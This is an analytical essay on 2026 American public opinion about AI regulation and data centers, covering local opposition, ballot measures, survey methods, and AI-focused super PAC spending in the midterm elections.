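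A simpler objection is that data centers change the land around them. One speaker at a hearing in Howell Township, Michigan, said a data center would "destroy our rural nature that we all love so much". Better engineering can't resolve that objection, because the speaker wanted the place to stay as it was. The developer can offer tax revenue and construction work in exchange, but a finished data center employs few people, and states often give up part of the tax revenue. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centers.

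### What local opposition has stopped

On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, population about 8,000, to object to a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. The commission usually drew an audience of about three. More than a hundred people spoke, almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Dan Bonello, one of the organizers, said the crowd included everyone from goths to "grandmas with walkers" and that "It's not political." In November the township imposed a six-month moratorium on data center development, and the developer later withdrew the project.

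Heatmap counted more than 25 data center projects canceled after local opposition in 2025, representing over $50 billion in planned spending. About 40% of projects that met local opposition were canceled. There had been only two cancellations in 2023 and six in 2024, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune reported that the research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth over $130 billion, that were canceled or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so this total is not directly comparable with Heatmap's count of cancellations.

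On November 3, 2026, voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban large data centers, or nearly all | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium on development | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules for unincorporated land | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
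| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against development | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement for development | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone land or allow data centers on it | 5 | Failed |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |

The side favoring limits lost only on the last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere, voters passed 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that favored development. They chose limits on data centers whether that meant voting yes or no, which rules out the explanation that people just vote yes, or just vote no, on measures they don't understand.

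The score still overstates how united the country is. Nine of the 40 votes against development were non-binding, and Ohio had 21 of the measures, over half of the total (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized or a developer has already made an offer, so these voters were not a representative sample of Americans. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. The poll is more representative, although support for bans falls when pollsters offer safeguards instead.

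One developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. Companies can also build abroad. Some opponents therefore want a national halt, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in a bill.

### Is it really about AI?

Observers disagree about how much local opposition to data centers has to do with AI. Egan, who writes for the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources, attributes it more to "not in my backyard" sentiment than to hostility to technology. He compares it to local fights over fracking, wind farms and power lines, where people raised the same objections about land, noise and water. Many factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers have met almost no opposition, which supports his view.

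Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centers, but he warned at Newsweek's post-election webinar against dismissing concerns about bills and water as irrational. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said there that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would help companies spy on them. When the moderators explained that data centers run GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why companies should build more.

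Both men could be right about different residents. Wind farms and warehouses don't usually make people worry about surveillance, so some of the opposition must come from what data centers are used for. But Cygnal's participants liked the technology they already had, such as GPS, and saw no reason to give up land or money for more of it.

### Do supporters of regulation dislike technology?

Most frequent users of AI told Navigator that they wanted more regulation, and Johns Hopkins University's spring 2026 survey found the same among daily users and people who like AI. The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans in October and found that 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% said the same about data centers (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

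Among people who used AI every day, 73% wanted more regulation, compared with 77% of weekly users, 78% of monthly users, 84% of those who used it less than monthly, and 76% of those who never used it. The people who never used AI were only three points above the daily users, whereas a general hostility to AI should have made them the group most in favor of regulation.

The 76% is eight points higher than the share in the University of Pennsylvania's summer survey who said the government had done too little. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the USC researchers' questions about data centers and trust in technology companies could also have made people more critical. The comparison between users and non-users is more reliable, because both groups took the same survey.

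Distrust of the companies is a much better explanation. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers. Most Republicans and most daily users distrusted them as well. The parties differed more on regulation, but 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little on AI.

On data centers, 59% of the same people did not trust the national government at all. Since 78% wanted it to regulate data centers more, at least 37% wanted more regulation from a government they did not trust at all. They may hope a law would restrain officials as well as companies, or they may distrust the companies more.

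People can distrust AI companies and still think AI is useful. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. For these people, a sensible policy might limit the companies' power while allowing scientific and medical work to continue.

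Some people oppose AI regardless of its benefits to them. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. To test whether this opposition was moral in a strict sense, the researchers asked opponents whether they would still object if the benefits were large, whether they objected to small amounts as well as large ones, and whether they thought the use was wrong everywhere. Most opponents' answers indicated that their opposition was moral in this sense.

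Absolute opposition ranges from a few percent of adults to perhaps a third or more, depending on the use. If 6% of people oppose a use, "most" of them could be just over 3% of the population, while most of 44% is at least 22%. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered (AI art, AI companionship and legal AI). Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the research, calls those who moralize AI a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

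Their views also predict how much they use AI. The researchers brought participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have helped them. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the moral scale used AI 42% less. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralizes AI more than five in six people do.

People who held these moral views usually gave practical reasons for them, which may explain why some arguments about data centers don't change minds. Some people who say that AI wastes water may reconsider after seeing the figures, while others may have objected to AI first and adopted the argument about water later. A poll that records only the stated reason would count both groups as worried about water.

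Other research suggests that people's moral objections to AI depend on how it is used. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025), 589 Americans judged 100 uses of AI, and their answers ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Whether a use seemed unnatural was one of five qualities that predicted their answers. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply than a person, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They still opposed automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

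Absolute opponents can't account for all of the demand for regulation. The use with the most opposition was opposed by 44% of people. Even if all of them opposed it outright and wanted more regulation, about 32 of the 76 percentage points of support for regulation in the USC survey would still come from people who don't. For the use that only 6% opposed, that figure would be at least 70 points.

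## Whether the motives belong to different people

The four motives for regulation could belong to four groups of people, or the same people could hold all of them. In the first case, a truck driver wants rules because he worries about his job, a mother because she worries about chatbots, and a reader of AI research because he worries about extinction, and none of them thinks much about the others' reasons. In the second case, the public has a general worry about AI, and most supporters are like Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up both driverless trucks and *The Terminator*. Only organizations would then focus on a single motive, because a union answers to its members and a child safety group to parents.

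Polls that report one worry at a time can't show whether the worries belong to different people or to the same people. Suppose a poll finds that half of adults are very worried about jobs and half about privacy. If the public consists of two equal groups, either pattern could produce that result. With separate blocs, 90% of one group and 10% of the other might worry about jobs, with the percentages reversed for privacy. With general worry, 90% of an anxious group and 10% of a calm group might worry about each. If the two worries are unrelated within each group, 9% of the public has both in the first case. In the second, 81% of the anxious group and 1% of the calm group have both, or 41% of the public.

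Most adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority both to protecting workers and to human control, but this overlap doesn't by itself show that the two concerns are related. If 80% of people hold each of two unrelated views, 64% will hold both by chance.

The same problem affects a finding that seems to favor general worry. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe by the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, found that people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about. A Swedish follow-up, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), found Swedes even more negative. For each social problem, Futurion subtracted the share of people who expect AI to make it worse within five years from the share who expect AI to improve it, so each negative balance could come from a different group of people.

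A better test is to compare each person's answers about different dangers. If the motives belong to separate blocs, people who worry about jobs should be no more worried than average about privacy, and traits such as occupation or politics should predict which dangers a person worries about. If the answers reflect a general worry about AI, people should differ mainly in how worried they are, and much less in which dangers worry them.

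### Sorting people by their answers

The simplest check is whether people who score high on one worry also score high on the others. Researchers often summarize this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with both the average correlation between questions and the number of questions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.87 for Americans' answers about eight worries, including losing a job to AI, scam calls made with AI, and an AI robot recommending cancer treatment. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so this result implies an average correlation of about 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If separate groups held separate worries, the average would be closer to zero or negative.

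An average can still hide a group that differs from the rest. Latent class analysis looks for such groups. The researcher assumes that the public contains a certain number of hidden classes, and that within each class the answers to different questions are unrelated. A computer then estimates how large each class is and how likely its members are to give each answer. If class *k* makes up a share π*ₖ* of the public, and its members give a particular answer to question *j* with probability ρ*ⱼₖ*, then the share of people with a particular set of answers to *J* questions is:

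Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* × ρ₁*ₖ* × ρ₂*ₖ* × … × ρ*_J_ₖ*

In the example of general worry, the share worried about both jobs and privacy is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.41. The computer works backwards from people's answers, adjusting the class sizes and probabilities until the formula reproduces those answers as closely as possible. Nobody specifies in advance which worries belong together, so the computer can find a class that worries only about jobs if the public contains a large one.

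### Four classes that differ in how much they worry

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied this method to 5,255 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center from August 12 to 18, 2024. Pew asked how concerned they were about biased decisions by AI, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and job loss. The analysis also used three broader questions, on excitement about AI, trust in it and the adequacy of regulation, and sorted respondents into four classes.

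| Class | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six concerns | Said regulation had not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 65% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often little or no concern | Divided |

No class worried about only one of jobs and privacy. In the Extreme Alarm class, the probability of answering "extremely concerned" ranged from 0.74 for job loss to 0.94 for impersonation and for misuse of personal information. If the answers were unrelated within the class, as the method assumes, between a quarter and just over half of its members would have given that answer to all six questions.

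Rafe and colleagues conclude that the classes differ in kind, not just in how alarmed they are. On the six concerns, however, the classes seem to differ mostly in degree. The three largest contain 89% of adults. In each of them, the usual answer is the same for all six questions, and it is one step away from the next class's answer. The differences in kind appear on other questions. For example, Moderate Skeptics had a lower opinion of AI drivers than the Extreme Alarm class did.

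Most support for regulation came from people who worried strongly about everything on the list. Assuming that a third of the AI Ambivalent class said regulation had not gone far enough, about 58% of all adults said so, and eight in ten of those supporters belonged to the two most worried classes. Support was 21 points higher among the very concerned than among the somewhat concerned, but only two points higher among the extremely concerned than among the very concerned.

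Personal traits predicted people's class poorly. A model with age, sex, education, income, race, region, party and several other traits had a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means the traits don't help at all. Men did have about twice the odds women had of being in the AI Ambivalent class instead of the Concerned Pragmatists. Black respondents and, to a lesser degree, Republicans were more likely to be in the Extreme Alarm class. But when Rafe and colleagues analyzed Republicans and Democrats separately, they found nearly the same four classes in each party.

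Some of this pattern may come from the way people fill in surveys. The six concerns shared the same five possible answers, and a person who clicks "extremely" for the first may click it for the rest out of habit. The four classes do not fully explain why the answers go together, because the researchers' check found that answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related within classes, including pairs among the six concerns.

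Pew's questions about driving give a partial check because they offered a different set of answers. The Extreme Alarm class also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems than other people did. Its members may worry more in general, or they may prefer strong answers on any subject. But the differences were small. On speeding, the most and least worried classes were about 0.2 points apart on a three-point scale. So a habit of giving strong answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap on AI, where the usual answers ranged from little concern to extreme concern.

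The survey had no question about extinction, and its six concerns did not include harm to children or the power of AI companies. It is good evidence that no large bloc cares only about jobs or only about privacy, but it can't show whether people who fear catastrophe are a separate group.

### Fear of extinction

An older survey did ask about extinction. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes their answers. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, so the levels of worry are out of date, but the relationships between the worries may have changed less.

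Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent personally, to people in the United States and to future generations. Alpha was 0.88, which for four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.65. The three statements about harm were worded almost identically, so they probably account for much of that correlation. But even if they correlated at 0.8 with one another, the extinction statement would still have to correlate at about 0.5 with each of them, on average, to produce the same alpha.

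Fear of extinction was less common than the other fears. Its average rating was 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. But most people who held it also expected other kinds of harm. This fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction did not make people care less about immediate harms.

Bullock and colleagues then averaged the four ratings into one measure of perceived risk. They tested how well it predicted support for slowing AI development and for a stronger set of policies that would ban AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. People one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for the bans, after allowing for demographic traits and trust in governments, companies and AI. Demographic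 traits and exposure to AI explained 6 to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

People who fear extinction call for bans on superhuman AI, so it is striking that a measure made up mostly of vaguer harms predicts support for such bans so well. Because the measure combines all four statements, it can't show how much of the effect came from fear of extinction. "Harmful to me personally" could mean losing a job, being scammed or being killed by a robot. Pew asked about job loss but not extinction, and the Sentience Institute's four statements mentioned extinction but not job loss, so neither survey can show how closely the two fears are correlated.

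### Does occupation or ideology matter?

If people who fear for their jobs formed a separate bloc, support for regulation should vary by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation was not significantly related to occupation, political ideology or trust in government. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who knew more about it, and it rose with age, education and income.

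This result is evidence against a bloc of threatened workers, but it isn't decisive. An occupational category can include both a translator and a dentist, who has much less to fear from AI. People can also worry about other people's jobs. Traits do divide people somewhat on narrower questions. In the Annenberg survey, employed Democrats were more worried about their own jobs than employed Republicans were.

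Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a proposal matters to people. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. Every proposal had three features set at random: whether it aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms would make the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Because of this randomization, proposals for safety and proposals for innovation were alike on average in every other way, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from the aim.

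Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. This gap slightly understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, and respondents then couldn't choose between aims. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety.

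The preference for safety was nearly the same for the workplace, policing and warfare. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but didn't vary with left-right ideology. General worry about AI would produce this pattern. Separate groups could produce the similar averages across the three settings, with one choosing safety at work and another choosing it in war, because the averages don't show whether the same people did both. People were asked only whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, not which risk they had in mind, so their answers don't settle the matter.

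### Two routes to the same answer in Germany

A German survey did ask people who saw AI as a risk to explain why in their own words. Interviewers phoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the federal government in June 2023, when the European Union's AI law was still a proposal. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) groups the answers about risk into five themes: job loss, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and uncertainty about society.

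The researchers analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join answers that depend directly on each other. If an arrow runs from voting intention to support for regulation, then knowing how people vote helps predict their support, even after accounting for the other answers with arrows pointing to it. If no path connects two answers, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A computer finds the arrows that best fit the data within limits the researchers set, such as not allowing opinions about AI to influence age or voting intention.

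Among people who saw AI as a risk, support for legal requirements depended on whether they thought the EU's rules were strict enough and on how they intended to vote. About 95% of left-wing voters in this group supported legal requirements, compared with 87% of right-wing voters. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, support depended only on their opinion of the EU's rules. Cremaschi and colleagues take this to mean that worried people reach their position partly through politics, while optimists judge the policy itself.

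The evidence for two routes is weak. If 90% of 1,506 respondents support something, only about 150 do not, and probably fewer than 100 of those saw AI as an opportunity. With numbers this small, the analysis could easily miss a real link to voting. About 77% of the sample had not heard of the EU's rules, so their opinion of the rules may only reflect how strict they wanted rules to be. About a fifth of respondents saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity, so they counted in both groups.

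In the German survey, among people who saw AI as a risk, the particular risk they named explained 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements, for all five themes. Someone who named job loss was about as likely to want legal requirements as someone who named loss of control. Support was 90%, so there was little variation to explain, but people with different fears mostly gave the same answer to a question this broad.

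The five themes were also linked to one another in the network. These links are limited evidence of general worry, because a link can mean either that people who named one risk also named the other or that they named only one of the two. The second pattern can occur even among people who worry about both risks, since people who answer an open question often stop after their first reason.

### Which worry comes first

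People can share all the worries and still differ in which one matters most to them. Blocs based on that difference would be hard to see in Pew's data, because people could be "extremely concerned" about everything. To find them, researchers need questions that make people choose between worries.

The Seismic Foundation looked for groups like this because it wants to mobilize them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains how the foundation sorted about 2,000 respondents in each of five countries. Respondents read fifteen pairs of opposed statements about AI and the world in general, and placed themselves on a scale between the statements in each pair. The analysts reduced these answers to a few underlying dimensions, then fitted a mixture model, which resembles latent class analysis but works with positions on a scale. The model produced twenty segments.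 The foundation picked five whose members were worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it, and were ready to take civic action.

Two of the five segments look like separate blocs at first. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active and heavy users of AI, and they worry most about their own jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The "World Guardians" are older and better off, feel less threatened at work, and worry about society. Among them, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. 60% think there is not enough regulation, the highest share of any segment.

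But the Urbanites also worry about misinformation, bias and children, and the Guardians also worry about job loss and scams. The segments differ more in emphasis than in which worries they have. They are also small, with an estimated 51 million people between them in five countries, including the United States and Germany. Seismic Foundation chose them because they were unusual, so their views aren't evidence of how the other segments think.

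Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which worry would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from giving every message the top rating.

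Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 25 to 34 responded more than others to messages about inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded more to messages about weapons of mass destruction. But messages about children still came second among people without children, which suggests that child safety matters to more than just parents. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

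A ranking shows the order of people's concerns but not how strong each one is. Someone who is terrified of extinction but more worried about next month's rent would rank extinction low. The respondents were also adults in general, not just supporters of regulation, and a message that would persuade someone to sign a petition may not be their main reason for wanting a law. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

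The results also depend on the wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. The foundation wrote the messages itself, and the paper argues at length that appeals to extinction don't work. But its authors have no obvious interest in that conclusion, since they take the risk of extinction seriously and want policies that would reduce it.

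General worry therefore describes most of the American public better than separate blocs do, at least for the concerns Pew asked about. Separate blocs better describe organizations, and perhaps the people most ready to act, who share most of the worries but put different ones first. Fear of extinction is the hardest to classify. In 2023 it mostly went along with other fears, but few people seem to put it first. Those who do, such as the protesters in San Francisco, could be a real bloc that is too small for these methods to detect. For example, Rafe and colleagues required every class to contain at least 5% of the sample, and they rejected a five-class version because the smallest class held only 1.5%.

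## How firm the support is

Skeptics suspect that support for AI regulation is broad but shallow. They expect people uneasy about AI to approve of any rule a pollster offers, lose interest when they hear what it would cost, and vote on other issues. The AI Policy Institute tested the first of these expectations on June 10 and 11, 2026, by making 1,007 likely voters choose between AI policies. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had a stake in the result. It also recruited respondents from web panels, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points is only a rough guide. *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full questions and results.

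### Standards, a ban or no rules

Respondents compared three policies for AI models, two at a time. With no rules, only a model's users would be responsible for illegal activity. With mandatory standards, developers would have to build in safety and security measures against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved it safe. Three more questions offered similar choices about data centers in the respondent's community.

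| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no rules | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no rules | Ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Data centers with safeguards or without | With safeguards, 73% to 6% | 20% |
| Data centers with safeguards or none at all | With safeguards, 47% to 38% | 15% |
| No data centers or data centers without safeguards | No data centers, 57% to 21% | 22% |

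Both questions about a ban on AI describe the same policy, a temporary ban, so their results can be compared. The descriptions differ only by a couple of words in the last sentence. The AI Policy Institute's summary makes this easy to miss, because it calls the policy an "outright ban" when reporting that it lost to standards and a "temporary ban" when reporting that it beat having no rules.

Voters as a whole therefore rank standards first, the ban second and no rules last. At most 21% can have the ban as their first choice, because only 21% picked it over standards. Since 63% picked the ban over no rules, at least 42 points of that support, or two-thirds, came from people who didn't pick the ban over standards. Up to 13 of those points could be people who were unsure. That leaves at least 29% of all voters who ranked the ban second, behind standards and ahead of no rules.

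The headline "63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI" would be accurate but misleading. Questions that offer no alternative can mislead even more. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That policy differs somewhat from the ban, which would also cover systems better than today's but no smarter than people. But the drop from 82% to 21% is too large for that difference alone to explain.

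If voters can't get mandatory standards, their first choice, most would rather stop the development of stronger models than have no rules, so companies that persuade Congress to reject those standards shouldn't assume that voters will accept that outcome.

### When people hear the other side

The questions about standards made them sound attractive. They described measures against bioweapons and loss of control without mentioning any cost, and standards were also the compromise between two extremes. But the institute gave the case against regulation in other questions, and majorities still supported it:

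- 71% supported and 13% opposed a bill requiring safety tests before release, after reading that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.
- 65% supported and 19% opposed a formal safety review, after reading about red tape.
- 59% supported and 23% opposed government testing, after reading that it could slow American AI development.
- 55% supported and 26% opposed shared international standards, after reading that China might continue "developing AI without restrictions".

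Support holds up against a counterargument, at least when an advocate of regulation writes the counterargument and presents the supporters' case just before it. In the Napolitan News Service poll, which mentioned the risk of losing the lead to a country like China, regulation was ahead by only ten points. The skeptics are right that a serious drawback can turn a large majority into a modest lead. An opponent with an advertising budget could also repeat that drawback for months, and a single sentence in a poll can't reproduce the effect of such a campaign.

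### Data centers with safeguards

Opposition to data centers looks firmer. Both questions used the same wording for a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community, and support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The ban was therefore not the first choice for at least a third of the 57%. But it could have been the first choice for up to 38% of respondents, compared with at most 21% for the ban on more powerful AI.

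The institute concluded that voters oppose "data centers without rules". That goes too far, because nearly four in ten would refuse a data center even with the rules on offer. Those rules covered the safety and transparency of AI systems and help for displaced workers. They did not address most local complaints, such as those about electricity bills, water and noise. Some of the 57% may have been rejecting unregulated AI more than the data center itself, since the question combined the two. Others may have preferred whatever sounded moderate.

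Voters also oppose data centers more when they are closer to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the year's polls, cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The local ballot measures, nearly all of which went against data centers, are better evidence of how firm opinion is than these polls because most of the results were binding.

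### How 56% and 1% can both be true

Even an opinion that people keep after hearing every counterargument may not affect an election. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. After the November midterms, two pollsters seemed to disagree completely about the salience of AI.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. But Mills quotes Cygnal's Brent Buchanan as saying AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

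Voters in NBC's poll rated each issue separately, so they could call any number of them important. Lundry reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centers, these add up to 382%, so the average voter gave high importance to almost four of the five issues. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" implies that voters in Cygnal's poll instead picked from a list. If every voter rated the importance of living costs ten out of ten and AI seven, all of them could tell NBC that AI was a major factor, but none would pick it from a list as the issue that drove their vote.

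The two pollsters also asked about different things. NBC's question covered data centers as well as AI, so it included people who worried about their electricity bills but didn't mind chatbots. If asked to pick one issue, those people might well have chosen the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses this point to defend its title, arguing that anger about data centers feeds broader anger about prices.

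Other polls fit this explanation. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About one in four called AI data centers crucial, close to NBC's 23%. Polls that asked for a single top issue got very low numbers, as Cygnal did. In NBC's October poll, 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. In a TrueDot poll of 1,952 registered voters, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues.

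TrueDot also measured how much the wording matters. It randomly split its sample in half and asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% of all respondents said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI, which depends on data centers and would benefit from a low number, paid for the poll. But because the split was random, the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording. NBC's 56% would probably also have been much lower if its poll had first given voters an easy way to say no.

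I think AI and data centers were a real consideration for perhaps a third of voters and the deciding one for very few. Even a few can change a result, because the margin moves by two points when 1% of voters switch candidates. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points. If 2.5% of voters switched to Brown because of data centers, the issue decided the race, but the people who care most about data centers may have planned to vote for him anyway.

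AI is also becoming a higher priority for Americans. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% named it as a policy priority in Navigator Research's September survey, more than double the share in December 2025, though it was still far behind jobs and the cost of living.

### What the super PACs bought

Super PACs that focus on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage. Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million of it, and technology investors' groups spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. By both counts, supporters of regulation spent at least as much as their opponents.

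The two large networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, the industry's network, got most of its money from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Public First relied heavily on Anthropic, whose chief executive and researchers also gave to the network's PACs. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry. A former aide to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

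Gage names the following general-election candidates whom the two large networks backed. The table leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future won.

| Candidate's party | Backed by Leading the Future (industry) | Backed by Public First (stronger rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Moskowitz won | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won |
| Republican | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost; Ricketts won |

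Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. All five Democrats won, including the one the industry supported, and seven of the eight Republicans lost, including four the safety network supported. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican the safety network supported.

The two groups that spent to defeat candidates have the most impressive record, which Gage summarizes as "11 for 11". That count includes Husted twice because he was on both groups' lists, so ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

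A win rate also depends on which races a group enters. The spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, counted 86 winners in 93 races. By the count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

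### Did AI help cause the Democratic wave?

Supporters of regulation can reply that AI helped cause the wave. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But the advocacy group Climate Power publicized that result, and a party winning nearly everywhere probably leads on many issues.

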